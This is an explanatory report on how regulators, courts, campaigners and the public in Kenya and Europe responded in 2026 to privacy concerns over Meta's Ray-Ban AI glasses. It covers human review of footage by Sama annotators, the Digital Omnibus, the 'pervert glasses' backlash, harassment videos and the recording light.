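The arrangement is to cover data flowing in both directions. Capital FM's *Kenya, EU move closer to landmark data protection agreement* (2026) predicts that it will bring investment to Kenya's outsourcing industry, to which Sama belonged. A company could then let annotators in Nairobi view European pictures without standard contractual clauses or its own study of Kenyan law. It would still need a legal basis, an Article 28 contract and a proper notice to the people in the pictures. The decision would not legalise earlier transfers that broke the rules.

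### Kenya's own law and its regulator

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 resembles the GDPR and applies to companies established in Kenya that process data there, wherever the people concerned live. The Act therefore protects the partner in Malmö against misconduct by Sama's Kenyan company. He would have more trouble using it against Meta, which denies being established in Kenya, because the Act applies to foreign companies only when they process data about people located in the country.

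As a processor, Sama had to follow the controller's instructions under a written contract, keep the data secure and report a breach to the controller within 48 hours. Processors may also have to register with the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC). The ODPC's courses for data protection officers cover registration and impact assessments (ODPC, 2025). The Act defines sensitive data more broadly than the GDPR in some ways, including property details, marital status and the names of a person's spouse and children, so a bank card that is ordinary data in Sweden might be sensitive in Kenya.

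The Oversight Lab, the campaign group that supports Sama's former workers, petitioned the ODPC on 6 March 2026 to investigate whether the people filmed had consented and whether the processing complied with the Act, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan rights group wants Meta’s smart glasses footage investigated*. The petition also raised covert filming and the possible use of Kenyans' own data to train Meta's AI. More than 150 organisations and individuals backed it. On 31 March the ODPC replied that it had already begun an investigation and would publish its findings, according to *Data Protection Commission launches probe into Ray-Ban Meta glasses* (Tongola, 2026).

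According to Innovation Village, the campaigners wanted an answer within 90 days. That deadline would have fallen in early June, but the ODPC had published no findings by early December. The Act sets the same 90-day limit for complaints, but the limit may not apply here, because Nation.Africa's *Kenya joins UK, US in probing controversial Ray-Ban Meta AI glasses* reports that the regulator opened the investigation on its own initiative.

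Kassait is now leaving after six years. Her nominated successor, Lydia Chelagat, still needed parliamentary vetting in November, according to Ngugi's *Lydia Chelagat Nominated as Kenya’s Data Commissioner to Succeed Immaculate Kassait* (2026). The ODPC issued its *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in July. In an interview about her departure, Kassait criticised organisations that collect personal information for one purpose and later feed it into AI tools. "Did they tell the data subject that the data will be repurposed?" she asked, in allAfrica's *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure* (2026). She was speaking generally, but her question also applies to a clip about a wardrobe.

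Even a finding against Sama might cost it little. Kenya's Data Protection Act caps fines at five million shillings (about $39,000) or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. The GDPR caps them at €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the limit for Meta is billions of dollars. Compensation in Kenya is uncertain. Rijo (2026) reports in *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award* that the High Court set aside an award over a clinic's camera because the clinic had not had a hearing. The judge added that the Act gives the regulator no express power to decide damages.

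In 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered Worldcoin, a foreign cryptocurrency project that had scanned Kenyans' eyes, to delete the data under the ODPC's supervision. But Worldcoin had collected its data in Kenya, while the records that would show whose bedrooms Sama's staff saw are probably on Meta's servers abroad. Kassait's list of the work she was leaving unfinished included legal reforms to help the ODPC pursue cross-border cases.

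## What European regulators, courts and legislators have done

Kenya's regulator may struggle to get records from Meta's servers abroad, but European authorities can deal directly with Meta's Irish subsidiary. So far, European authorities and politicians have focused on wearers' ability to film people secretly. Only a few European actions concern what happens to images after Meta receives them.

### Letters to Meta

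The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) reacted first. Figueiredo and Brandstätter reported that within a week of the Swedish investigation, both had written to Meta to ask how it protects users' privacy. They wrote in response to the accounts from Nairobi, so their letters concern human review directly. Neither authority has published Meta's reply.

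No formal inquiry into the footage by Ireland's DPC, the ICO or Sweden's IMY was public by early December. IMY has an interest in the case but limited power over Meta, because under the GDPR the lead authority is the one in the country where a company has its main EU establishment, which for Meta is the DPC. IMY can pass complaints to the DPC and comment on its draft decisions. It issued guidance on smart glasses in March, according to *Filmed by Meta's glasses without their knowledge* (Rolland-Calligaro, 2026), but published it among its pages for private individuals, so it is mainly advice for people who wear the glasses.

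Since Brexit, the UK's ICO has not had to wait for Ireland's DPC, and it can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A letter is a much weaker tool than an inquiry. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the regulator's supervision of AI products as voluntary and separate from its formal inquiries. The supervision is meant to get companies to fix problems before they launch a product in Europe. In an inquiry, the DPC can demand documents, order a company to stop and impose a fine. But inquiries are slow. The one into Facebook's transfers of data to the United States ran from August 2020 to May 2023 and ended with a fine of €1.2 billion.

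In September 2021 the DPC and its Italian counterpart asked Facebook to show that the small light on Ray-Ban Stories alerted bystanders. The next model had a larger light, possibly because of this request. Human review is harder to supervise, because regulators can inspect the light themselves but have to rely on Meta to describe what its contractors do. An inquiry could obtain records showing whose pictures Sama's staff opened, a question Meta has avoided.

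The DPC's latest statement on AI training (DPC, 2026), published on 4 December, concerns AI agents, which are programs that act for a user in services such as email. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents could read. The DPC told them this would break the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. It also told companies that they may use special category data, such as health data, for training only "in full compliance with the GDPR". The DPC did not name the companies or mention glasses, camera footage or human review, so it is unclear from the statement how the DPC would treat a clip from someone's bedroom.

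### Hamburg takes the glasses apart

Hamburg's data protection authority published a 53-page report on the glasses on 10 September. Its investigators dismantled a first-generation Ray-Ban Meta, monitored the phone app's traffic and asked Meta for the data it had logged, according to *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (Rijo, 2026). They could not read the memory chip, and most of the traffic was encrypted. Like the Swedish reporters, they could not trace a picture from Meta's servers to a contractor.

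In the investigators' tests, the glasses rarely started by mistake. When they did, the cause was a similar-sounding word such as "metamorphosis", and the system usually detected the error and stopped recording. The glasses also responded almost only to the wearer's own voice. These results make it less likely that misheard wake phrases produced most of the intimate footage, but they don't rule it out, since even a rare error will happen often across millions of pairs. The investigators were also testing the wake phrase, not whether the assistant uses the camera unnecessarily after a genuine request. In October, after the tests, owners complained about unprompted recordings following a software update.

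The investigators also found that the capture LED on second-generation glasses stays off when the wearer asks Meta AI about their surroundings. This agrees with Meta's paper on bystanders and contradicts press accounts that the light comes on for every capture.

The Hamburg authority concluded that neither consent nor legitimate interest generally gives Meta a legal basis for training AI on conversations with the glasses that include other people's faces or voices. No other European regulator has published a finding so closely related to Sama's work, but Hamburg relied on the law and a laboratory test and used no evidence from Nairobi.

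The authority also holds wearers responsible. It believes they lose the GDPR's exemption for household activities if they film uninvolved strangers or allow Meta to train AI on their recordings, according to *Smart Glasses and the GDPR* (Krempl, 2026). The woman in Malmö who asks about a wardrobe could then be responsible for her partner's image because of a setting she never opened. That seems harsh, and a court might well disagree with the authority.

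Hamburg's data protection authority considers the glasses lawful only in exceptional cases because bystanders can't easily see the recording light, Reuter (2026) reported in *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken*. Two weeks earlier, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, had said it could not ban the glasses because the light does make recording noticeable, according to Nicolaus (2026) in *Debatte um Smart Glasses*. German law prohibits devices that look like ordinary objects and can secretly record people, a rule the agency used against a talking doll in 2017.

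The two agencies apply different laws, but both depend on whether people notice and understand the light. A survey by HateAid, a German group that campaigns against digital violence, supports Hamburg's position. It found that 61% of adults did not recognise the LED as a recording signal, Soares reports. HateAid wants a sales ban, so it has a stake in the result.

Nicolaus (2026) reported in *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen* that the Hamburg authority considers the glasses designed for face recognition. The investigators found database tables for faces in the app, but the tables were empty, and they concluded that the feature was not running.

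In August 2019, after the reports about Google's assistant, Hamburg's data protection authority opened urgent proceedings to stop Google from having people listen to recordings. Google agreed to suspend the practice across the EU for at least three months. The authority relied on Article 66 of the GDPR, which lets a national regulator take temporary measures on its own territory without waiting for the lead authority. No regulator is known to have used the article over Meta's glasses. One difficulty would be showing urgency, because the European privacy policy Meta introduced in March no longer lists pictures among the data it uses to improve its products.

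### The European board's statement and the Dutch advice

On 13 October the EDPB adopted its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), which it calls preliminary. The statement is not binding and names no manufacturer, according to *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* (Rijo, 2026). Most of it concerns smart glasses in general, but parts apply directly to Meta AI.

The board writes that a company is a controller when it analyses an image from the glasses to answer a wearer's question and other people appear in that image. This describes an ordinary visual query. The board says a controller "should not rely on the users' actions" to meet its own duties, such as informing the people in the picture. Sunglass Hut's staff briefing tells wearers to get people's consent before recording, but on the board's view that does not fulfil Meta's duty to bystanders.

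The EDPB adds in its summary that a company reusing the picture for a new purpose must make sure that purpose is compatible with the original one. Rijo reports that, for AI training on bystanders' data, the board considers consent difficult to obtain and legitimate interest "particularly difficult to demonstrate". This is less absolute than Hamburg's position, because a company could still try to demonstrate legitimate interest. Human review raises the same problem even if nobody trains a model on the results.

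Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, wants it to be obvious when the glasses are recording, and suggests bright lights, sounds, phone notifications or distinctive designs. These measures would help prevent covert filming but would do little about human review of the footage.

The statement may have more influence than its status suggests, because it sets out the shared view of the national authorities that make up the board, and those same authorities would review any draft decision by the DPC against Meta.

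On 19 November the Dutch data protection authority recommended that consumers hold off buying camera glasses with AI features for everyday use, according to Soares. It had examined six models, and its advice concerns such glasses in general, not only Meta's. The advice does not stop shops from selling them. A national authority can warn the public without involving the DPC, so a warning is one of the few quick steps open to it.

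Other authorities have published guidance on smart glasses in general. Luxembourg's CNPD, in *Getting a clearer picture of smart glasses* (2026), explains how they work and what obligations may apply. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, called for vigilance in *Smart glasses* and reported a survey of 2,128 adults, 67% of whom saw the glasses as a privacy risk. It ran the survey in January, a month before the Swedish investigation into the annotators' work, so the respondents were not reacting to that investigation.

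In June, the data protection authorities of the G7 countries noted a growing number of reports that workers may view intimate footage from smart glasses (G7 DPAs, 2026). They were citing the media, so their statement adds no new evidence.

### The attempt to stop sales in the Netherlands

Three Dutch organisations, the consumers' association Consumentenbond and the foundations Offlimits and The Firewall, asked a court in Amsterdam on 26 November to ban sales of the glasses in the Netherlands, according to Gore-Langton (2026) in *Meta could face Dutch ban on camera glasses over secret filming*. Soares reports that they also want Meta to change glasses it has already sold and to stop training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. The court is due to rule by 24 December.

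Offlimits and The Firewall want a sales ban over covert filming. They argue that the glasses breach Dutch criminal laws against filming people without their consent, according to Darroch's *Privacy campaigners to ask court to ban sale of Meta AI glasses* (2026). Their lawyers had already demanded that Meta withdraw the product. The groups want the ban to last for as long as people can use the glasses to record secretly, according to Nieuws.nl's *Meta-bril voor rechter* (2026), so Meta could in principle return to the market with a better warning signal.

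In the Netherlands it is an offence to photograph someone secretly in a home with a device whose presence has not been made clear. Meta could reply that the wearer commits this offence, and that most wearers never do. To hold Meta liable on this ground, a judge would have to accept that the seller is responsible because the design makes the offence easy. Meta has publicly defended the design by saying that the LED warns bystanders and that the camera stops working if someone covers the light. The Bundesnetzagentur's view of the light supports Meta's defence, while the groups can cite Hamburg's tests and the Dutch authority's advice from the week before the hearing.

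The case is a *kort geding*, a fast procedure in which a judge makes a provisional decision without fully examining the evidence. The claimants must show that the matter is urgent, and the losing side can appeal. In October 2025 the same court used this procedure to order Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram a lasting choice of a feed that isn't based on profiling. Its judges are therefore willing to make Meta change a product, but taking one off the market is more drastic. If the judge finds the light inadequate, an order to improve it would be a natural compromise.

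The demand about AI training is the one most closely related to the work at Sama. It concerns future conduct, so the groups don't have to prove that anyone in Nairobi saw Dutch footage. Meta could answer that its European policy already excludes pictures from product improvement. If Meta follows that policy, a ban would change little for the company in practice, but it would replace a policy Meta can rewrite with a court order it has to obey. Even if the groups win completely, human review might continue, because it can be done without training.

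### The German consumer federation

On 24 November the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) announced legal action over the glasses. It has sued the company that sells the Ray-Ban glasses and separately opened proceedings against Meta, according to iBusiness' *Smart Glasses* (2026). RETAIL-NEWS's *Smart Glasses* (2026) identifies the company already in court as Luxottica. The headline of vzbv's own announcement, *Smart Glasses*, and Geo News' *Meta, Ray-Ban face lawsuit in Germany over smart glasses* (2026) describe the action more simply as a lawsuit against Meta and Ray-Ban.

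German consumer groups usually begin with a warning letter that asks a company to promise to stop, and sue if it refuses. If vzbv is doing this, Meta may still be able to avoid a trial.

| Company | What vzbv objects to | Stage in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Luxottica | Buyers don't learn that using the glasses in public can break data protection law | Lawsuit filed |
| Meta | Misleading advertising, and a design that gives bystanders too little warning | Proceedings opened |

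The complaint against Luxottica fits Hamburg's view that wearers can be liable. vzbv's position is that buyers should know before they pay if they could break the law by wearing the glasses through a railway station. Luxottica could respond that shops sell phones and action cameras, which people can also misuse, without such warnings. vzbv's best answer is that bystanders can usually see when someone points a phone at them. La Rocco reports in *Smart Glasses* that vzbv considers the LED barely visible.

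These actions concern the glasses in general. Most of vzbv's published arguments are about what wearers may do to other people, whereas the American plaintiffs accuse Meta of hiding what it does with their pictures. Because vzbv is seeking an injunction, a victory would change how the companies sell or design the glasses but would not compensate anyone whose footage reached an annotator. HateAid's separate criminal complaint against Meta and several sellers also centres on secret filming.

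### What the European Parliament asked

Legislators first responded on 4 March, when 35 members of the European Parliament sent the European Commission a priority question about the annotators, *Privacy risks and GDPR compliance issues linked to Meta's smart glasses* (Dibrani, Fritzon and colleagues, 2026). Most of the members were social democrats, and none belonged to the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group. They cited the Swedish investigation and asked how the Commission would work with national authorities to make Meta follow the rules on consent and international transfers. They also asked it to commit to fully assessing the privacy risks of any changes to the GDPR.

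Parliament's rules give the Commission three weeks to answer a priority question. The Commission's public position has been that new rules are unnecessary. In September its spokesman Markus Lammert, answering questions about smart glasses in general, told reporters that the EU already had "a robust legal framework" and that data protection authorities were responsible for enforcing it, according to Eunews' *Smart glasses* (2026). He is right about enforcement, since the Commission can't fine a company under the GDPR. But that leaves the first of the members' questions to the DPC, which has not announced an inquiry.

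Political attention then moved from the annotators to covert filming. According to Rolland-Calligaro, members of the liberal Renew group asked the Commission in June about men who film women in the street to promote seduction coaching. The European consumer organisation BEUC also wrote a letter about covert filming, *Covert surveillance through "smart" glasses must not become the norm in Europe*.

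Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have since called for a common EU position on smart glasses. According to Soares, they cited face recognition, weak protection for bystanders and new forms of violence against women. Neither Ireland, whose regulator leads on Meta, nor Sweden was among the five. At a ministers' meeting around the beginning of December, the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen accepted that the glasses need safeguards and said their benefits for medicine and disabled people do not exempt them from EU law. But she too expressed confidence in the existing rules.

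### Legitimate interest and the right to object

The members of Parliament who asked about changes to the GDPR had the Digital Omnibus in mind. The Commission proposed this package in November 2025 to simplify the EU's digital rules, including those on using personal data for AI. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on the data protection part on 21 October 2026. The reform would cover all AI training, including training on pictures from the glasses. It is not yet law, because Parliament also has to agree.

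The Council's text names legitimate interest as a possible legal basis for AI training. It drops the Commission's proposal to give people an unconditional right to object and refers instead to Article 21, the GDPR's existing rule on objections.

| Question | GDPR today | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can legitimate interest justify AI training? | Possibly, under the general rule | Possibly, and the text names AI explicitly | Possibly, and the text names AI explicitly |
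| Must a person give reasons for objecting? | Yes, relating to their particular situation | No | Yes, under Article 21 |
| Can the company continue anyway? | Yes, if it demonstrates compelling grounds that override the person's interests | No | Yes, on the same condition |

If a man learned that Meta had a clip of him undressing and objected to its use for training, the Commission's proposal would require Meta to stop without asking why. Under Article 21, he would have to explain how the use affects him, which would be easy in this case. Meta would then have to stop unless it could prove compelling reasons to continue, and it is hard to think of any for that clip. Someone fully dressed in the background of a restaurant picture would find it much harder to give a reason particular to them.

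The argument for naming legitimate interest explicitly is that it would make the law clearer without changing it much. The EDPB accepted in December 2024 that a company can rely on this basis to develop AI if it passes the usual tests. In May 2025 a higher court in Cologne accepted Meta's claim of legitimate interest and refused to stop it from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. An explicit rule would spare companies from arguing the point again in each country. A practical argument against an unconditional right to object is that removing one person's data from a trained model is difficult. Meta told the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) in April that it welcomed the Digital Omnibus and wanted more simplification, according to the EDPS's *Minutes of the meeting with Meta on 20 April 2026* (2026). The minutes mention the glasses among the products Meta is investing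 in, but record no discussion of contractors.

Kleanthi Sardeli of the privacy group noyb objects that people would have to justify themselves while companies kept using their data. She told Soares that the Council's text would allow companies "to continue training without obstacles". Her criticism is strong if the text is compared with the Commission's proposal, which would have given people a simple way to refuse, but weaker if it is compared with current law, which gives Europeans no unconditional right to object to AI training. Meta says it honours the objections it receives through its form, and if so it already does more than Article 21 requires. "Without obstacles" also goes too far, since a company would still have to show that training on the data was necessary and that its interest outweighed the rights of the people concerned.

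Because of those tests, the Council's position does not contradict the statement on smart glasses that the EDPB had adopted eight days earlier. Governments can name AI training as a possible legitimate interest, and regulators can still conclude that a company will rarely pass the tests when it uses pictures of bystanders. The Cologne case concerned posts that adults had made public themselves, and Meta had told users about the training and offered them a way to object. By contrast, a wearer's partner who is recorded walking through a bedroom has not made the picture public and may not know it exists.

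Naming legitimate interest as a legal basis would also leave the stricter rules on special category data in place. The Commission's proposal included an exception for sensitive data that ends up in a training set despite a company's efforts to keep it out, but the company would have to remove any it found unless removal took disproportionate effort. An annotator who opens a clip of a couple having sex has found such data, and deleting one clip before training is easy.

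For most bystanders, the wording of the right to object will matter less than whether they learn they were recorded. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, HateAid's managing director, told Soares, "The first hurdle is: Do you know that you are filmed?" Even if a bystander objected in advance to all use of their image, finding that person in other people's footage could require the face recognition that worries the five governments.

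## The "pervert glasses" backlash

Public anger over the glasses also centres on wearers filming people without their knowledge, and has led to the nickname "pervert glasses". The name spread after the Swedish investigation, but most of the later coverage applies it to men who secretly film women and post the videos, a different problem from contractors viewing what wearers send to Meta AI.

### Where the name came from

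Some of the earliest known uses of "pervert glasses" are posts on Bluesky. Tangermann collected them in *People Are Calling Meta Ray-Bans “Pervert Glasses”* while the investigation was still recent, and writes that users "quickly embraced" the name in response to it. One user was glad that people were "settling on the term", which suggests it was already in circulation. Another wanted to keep repeating it until "our Facebook aunties" picked it up. Unease about the glasses predated the name. Boone Ashworth of Wired wrote in a review the previous November that he couldn't help feeling like a creep in them.

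*Reframing smart glasses as 'pervert glasses'*, from the cybersecurity newsletter This Week in Security, also credits the reports from Nairobi with making the name popular. But in late July Fortune (2026) traced it to prank videos and clips of pickup artists, and The Economist's *How tech firms hope to beat the backlash against ‘pervert glasses’* (2026) gave much the same explanation in September.

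Both accounts are probably right about different months. The Nairobi story made the name popular in the spring, but the name never fit that story well, since many of the wearers were exposed too and the annotators were doing the job Sama gave them. Even in Tangermann's article, one user is thinking of wearers and wants technology to protect people "from creeps". The name fit the pickup videos much better. Engadget's *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them* (2026) describes "Meta Glasses" repeatedly trending on Meta's own Threads app by early July, and links the surge to a cheaper range of glasses and reports of an unreleased face recognition feature.

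### The pickup videos

In a typical video, a man wearing the glasses walks up to a woman in a shop, outside a café or on her way home and tries a pickup line. She laughs nervously or tells him to go away, and he persists. He posts the recording on Instagram. According to the University of Sydney (2026), the men want a phone number or an Instagram handle, and then use the video to impress an audience. They film some women at work, at the gym or on the beach in swimwear.

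Three researchers at the university, Joanne Gray, Marcus Carter and Ben Egliston, studied 350 Instagram videos posted between September 2023 and March 2026, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Show How Meta's 'Pervert Glasses' Are Used to Harass Women* (2026). Harassment tended to be more severe when the filming was more covert. The correlation doesn't establish whether hidden cameras embolden men or whether men who plan to behave badly prefer hidden cameras. Anyone could comment on 93.3% of the posts, and viewers often blamed the women for being unfriendly. In one case the BBC reported, the video was posted with the woman's phone number, and men called her for weeks and came to her workplace to repeat lines from the video.

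The researchers found the videos by searching for hashtags and keywords that pickup artists use. Because intent is hard to judge, they kept videos that looked staged. Their sample therefore can't be used to estimate what share of wearers film people secretly, but it shows that the practice began long before the public heard about the annotators in Nairobi.

In July Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said the platform would take down videos that harass people in this way. Almost a month later, 404 Media's reporter still easily found pages of them, though the search doesn't show how many Instagram had already removed.

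### One name for two harms

A man who posts a pickup video has chosen to film and publish it. He doesn't need Meta AI for either, so the video can go from his gallery to Instagram without entering the review process that Sama worked on. Thousands of people may see it, and the woman may find out about it when strangers start to abuse her. By contrast, few people saw the wife in the bedside-table clip, and they had signed confidentiality agreements, but she will probably never learn that they saw her.

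The remedies also differ. A brighter recording light would help a woman being filmed in the street, but an opt-out from human review would not. They can conflict, too, because Meta relies partly on people to enforce its rules. A serious effort to remove harassing videos would mean more employees or contractors watching them.

Campaigners often link the two harms. The Good Law Project, a British campaign group, uses the nickname and warns women about a product that combines a hidden camera with a database. Headlines have also applied the nickname to the human review story, where it began. Fortune, for example, used "perv glasses" in a headline about the American lawsuit over that review. Cole reported that Senators Wyden and Markey complained of invasions of "users' and bystanders' privacy".

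It makes sense to connect the contractors' review of footage with the harassment videos because Meta develops the camera, owns the platform where the videos appear, and stores the pictures wearers send to its assistant. Some owners have reacted to both issues. Danielle, a travel host in Florida, told Engadget that she has not worn her glasses since reading first about the contractors and then about men harassing women.

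But Sarah Saska, a researcher quoted in Vogue Business and cited by This Week in Security, worries that the nickname "shrinks the problem to one creep on a train". She includes human review of footage among the larger dangers it obscures. Her worry fits how attention shifted in 2026, when the nickname kept the glasses in the news, but increasingly for something other than what the annotators had described.

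### Prosecutors, courts and swimming pools

| When in 2026 | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| By mid-June | The city of Potsdam, Germany | Banned smart glasses from its public pools |
| July | Activists in London | Replaced adverts for the glasses with spoofs |
| August | Courts in England and Wales | Began requiring people to hand in Meta's glasses at the entrance |
| 12 August | HateAid | Announced a criminal complaint in Germany |
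| September | Prosecutors in Paris | Investigated the glasses |
| October | Hans Anders, a chain of opticians | Ended sales in its Dutch and Belgian shops |
| December | Two Austrian campaign groups | Called for a complete ban, with over 31,000 signatures on a petition |

HateAid's complaint went to a cybercrime unit of the Frankfurt prosecutors, according to its German press release, *Big Brother auf der Nase* (2026). An English version, *Big Brother is watching*, lists the accused as the managers of Meta's Irish subsidiary, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retail chains (Fielmann, Apollo-Optik, Mister Spex and MediaMarkt). HateAid considers selling the glasses a crime in itself, so it holds retailers responsible as well as the manufacturer.

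HateAid relies on Germany's ban on disguised devices intended for secret filming or listening, according to Schmidt (2026), in *Die Zukunft des Sehens?*. Whether the ban covers Meta's glasses therefore depends largely on the meaning of "intended". HateAid argues that glasses that look ordinary but contain a working camera meet the definition. Meta can reply that nobody would put a recording light on a device intended for secret filming. Germany's network regulator agrees with Meta that people can notice the light, which will make a prosecution harder.

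The complaint is also at a very early stage. According to a news report reposted in Slashdot's *German Advocacy Group Lodges Criminal Complaint Over Meta AI Glasses* (2026), the prosecutors confirmed receiving it and said they would routinely check whether there were grounds for a fuller investigation. MediaMarkt's parent company said it took the complaint very seriously and that its contracts require suppliers to obey the law.

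Eunews reports that the restriction in England and Wales applies only in courts, where visitors give up the glasses on arrival and collect them as they leave. The concern is that someone could record testimony or photograph a witness. People in both countries can still buy the glasses and wear them in the street. Some British cinemas were also considering restrictions, partly to prevent film piracy.

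By late August schools, restaurants and entertainment venues had also begun to ban the glasses, according to Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026). Some Irish businesses did the same. Organisers of the hacker conference DEF CON reportedly allowed no exceptions and reminded people with prescription smart glasses to pack another pair. Potsdam's swimming pools also banned the glasses, according to Reuter's *Ich sehe was, was du nicht siehst* (2026).

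These rules are easy to enforce in a court, which can check everyone at the door, but much harder in a restaurant, where a waiter has to spot the glasses. They can help against both harms, because glasses left at the entrance to a pool record no footage to post on Instagram or send to an annotator. But most of the scenes that annotators described seem to have taken place in people's homes, where the wearer decides whether to allow the glasses.

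Some people try to protect themselves from being filmed. Apps can warn users that smart glasses are nearby, according to This Week in Security. *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed* (Hong, 2026) covers a range of such methods, not all of which work. A columnist for The Irish Times (2026) argued that a culture of surveillance can triumph completely only if people relax their own norms about recording. By that measure, the bans and the nickname are both resistance. A Ray-Ban executive seemed less concerned and responded to the spoof adverts in London with a laughing emoji, according to *Only Ray-Ban execs can see the humor in 'pervert' smart glasses ad* (Rao, 2026).

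### Whether anyone notices the light

Meta's defence against the charge of secret filming rests largely on the capture LED. In HateAid's survey, 61% of adults did not recognise the LED as a recording signal, and 65% could not confidently tell the glasses from ordinary ones. The closest comparison is an American survey in *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026), from the commercial site Security.org, in which only 20% of adults were very confident that they could recognise smart glasses. The question was different, but the result makes HateAid's 65% figure easier to believe.

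A warning light works only if people see it and understand it. HateAid's first figure concerns understanding. *Wer erkannt wird* (2026), a German blog post, reports that Hamburg's data protection authority found the light hard to see in many surroundings, especially in sunshine. If, for illustration, half of the people in front of the glasses notice the light and 39% of those know what it means, the light warns roughly one person in five.

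In early July, Meta announced its main response, a software update that shuts off the camera if the glasses detect that someone has damaged or destroyed the light, not just covered it. Fortune describes the update as being for second-generation glasses, while Engadget reports that it is mandatory for all of Meta's smart glasses. The difference matters because Meta still sells the first generation. Meta also threatened legal action against people who promote services for disabling the light, many of which had been advertised on Meta's own platforms.

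The update should stop the crudest kind of tampering, but in Hamburg's tests the glasses checked for a covered light only when a video began, so a wearer could start filming and then tape over the light. The authority published those results two months after Meta's announcement, though it may have run the tests earlier. The update also doesn't help when the light works but nobody notices it, which is the problem HateAid's survey describes.

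Meta rejected adding a shutter sound because it thinks a sound loud enough for bystanders to hear would be impractical on glasses. Phones sold in Japan have made such a sound for many years. It would be less useful for video, though, because people who walk into view after recording starts would miss it.

Fortune's report on the update also discusses Meta's always-recording "super-sensing" prototype. Meta was strengthening the light on its current glasses while executives discussed leaving it off on a future pair. It would be odd for Meta to defend today's glasses by pointing to the light and then sell a more intrusive pair without one, though the prototype may never reach shops in that form.

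### Disabled wearers and the comparison with phones

Karina Henseleit, a German adviser on disability inclusion who has been blind from birth, uses smart glasses to have her reflection described, including any stains on her clothes. *Wer erkannt wird* quotes a podcast by the computer magazine c't in which she said she is now unsure when to put the glasses on and when to leave them off. A c't editor on the same podcast said that people who wear smart glasses are under general suspicion.

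Aestumanda (2026), a blogger who writes about disability, accepts that nobody should have to put up with covert recording and that Meta has earned much of the distrust. But the blogger objects that critics treat the benefits as trivial, writing, "They are not trivial to me." Under a ban without exceptions, someone whose only prescription glasses contain a camera may have to choose between entering a building and being able to see inside it, and a blind visitor may lose an aid that has no ordinary substitute.

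*Smart glasses and online safety* (2026), by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, discusses discreet design and accessibility together, and the two are hard to separate. Many disabled people would rather use an aid that doesn't make them stand out, but glasses that look ordinary also hide the camera from everyone else. HateAid wants colour-coded cameras and limits on recording like those for dashcams. Colour coding would make the glasses more conspicuous, but it might also spare people like Henseleit some suspicion if others could see at once that the camera was off. Many of the people Engadget interviewed said they would welcome stronger privacy features, such as a more prominent light.

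Disabled people have reasons for caution too. According to *Wer erkannt wird*, Meta wanted to offer face recognition to blind people first and then to everyone. A blind person would find it extremely useful to know who has just walked into the room. But if Meta planned a general release, that benefit isn't enough to decide whether everyone else should have face recognition.

Defenders of the glasses also point out that people film covertly with phones and action cameras, while petitions and criminal complaints mostly target glasses. Phones don't have a recording light. 404 Media mocked Meta for this argument in a satirical guide to telling its glasses from an iPhone, but the argument is partly right. Someone can easily film a stranger across a train carriage with a phone held low. The pickup videos, however, require filming a woman's face at close range during a conversation without her noticing,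 which is much harder with a phone but easy with the glasses.

### Has demand changed?

No published figure shows a fall in sales. EssilorLuxottica's wearables revenue grew 21% in the third quarter of 2026, at the height of the backlash. Meta has kept launching products, including its cheaper range and a pair called Starfire made with Kylie Jenner.

Growth has slowed a great deal from 2025, when EssilorLuxottica's sales of AI glasses more than tripled. The backlash could be one cause, but companies rarely keep tripling their sales, cheaper models bring in less money per pair, and the wearables figure includes hearing products. The available figures can't separate the effect of the bad publicity from these other factors.

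Surveys are no better at showing a change, because each one captures a single moment. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, surveyed 1,164 people aged 16 or over by phone between mid-May and mid-June, after the reports from Nairobi but before the anger peaked. Schmidt reports that 43% were interested in wearing smart glasses, 52% ruled it out and 15% had already used a pair. But 76% did not want anyone to record them with such glasses. Since 43% and 76% add up to 119%, at least 19% of respondents were interested in wearing the glasses but did not want others to record them with a pair.

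In Austria, 69% of survey respondents said they felt uneasy when people around them wore smart glasses, and 41% felt very uneasy, according to APA-OTS's *Umfrage zeigt* (2026). The campaign group #aufstehn, which wants a ban, commissioned the survey, but Bitkom, which represents companies that would lose from one, also found that a large majority were uncomfortable with other people wearing the glasses.

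The American survey found that 25% of people without smart glasses were at least slightly likely to buy a pair within a year, and 59% were unlikely to. Its estimate of up to 64 million possible American buyers seems to include everyone who was even slightly likely to buy. The estimate is about nine times the number of pairs EssilorLuxottica sold worldwide in 2025, so it is a poor forecast. The survey also found that privacy and cost were main reasons for not buying.

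Meta may be preparing for customers who don't want a camera. In mid-September, Hall (2026) asked in *Meta's next smart glasses might not have a camera at all* whether the era of "pervert glasses" was over, and the Straits Times soon afterwards announced camera-free Ray-Bans in a headline. Glasses with only speakers and microphones would avoid most of the problems with pictures, though Meta could still have people review voice recordings. They also couldn't read a medicine label to a blind person. Meta might have made them even without the backlash, since many owners mainly want music and calls.

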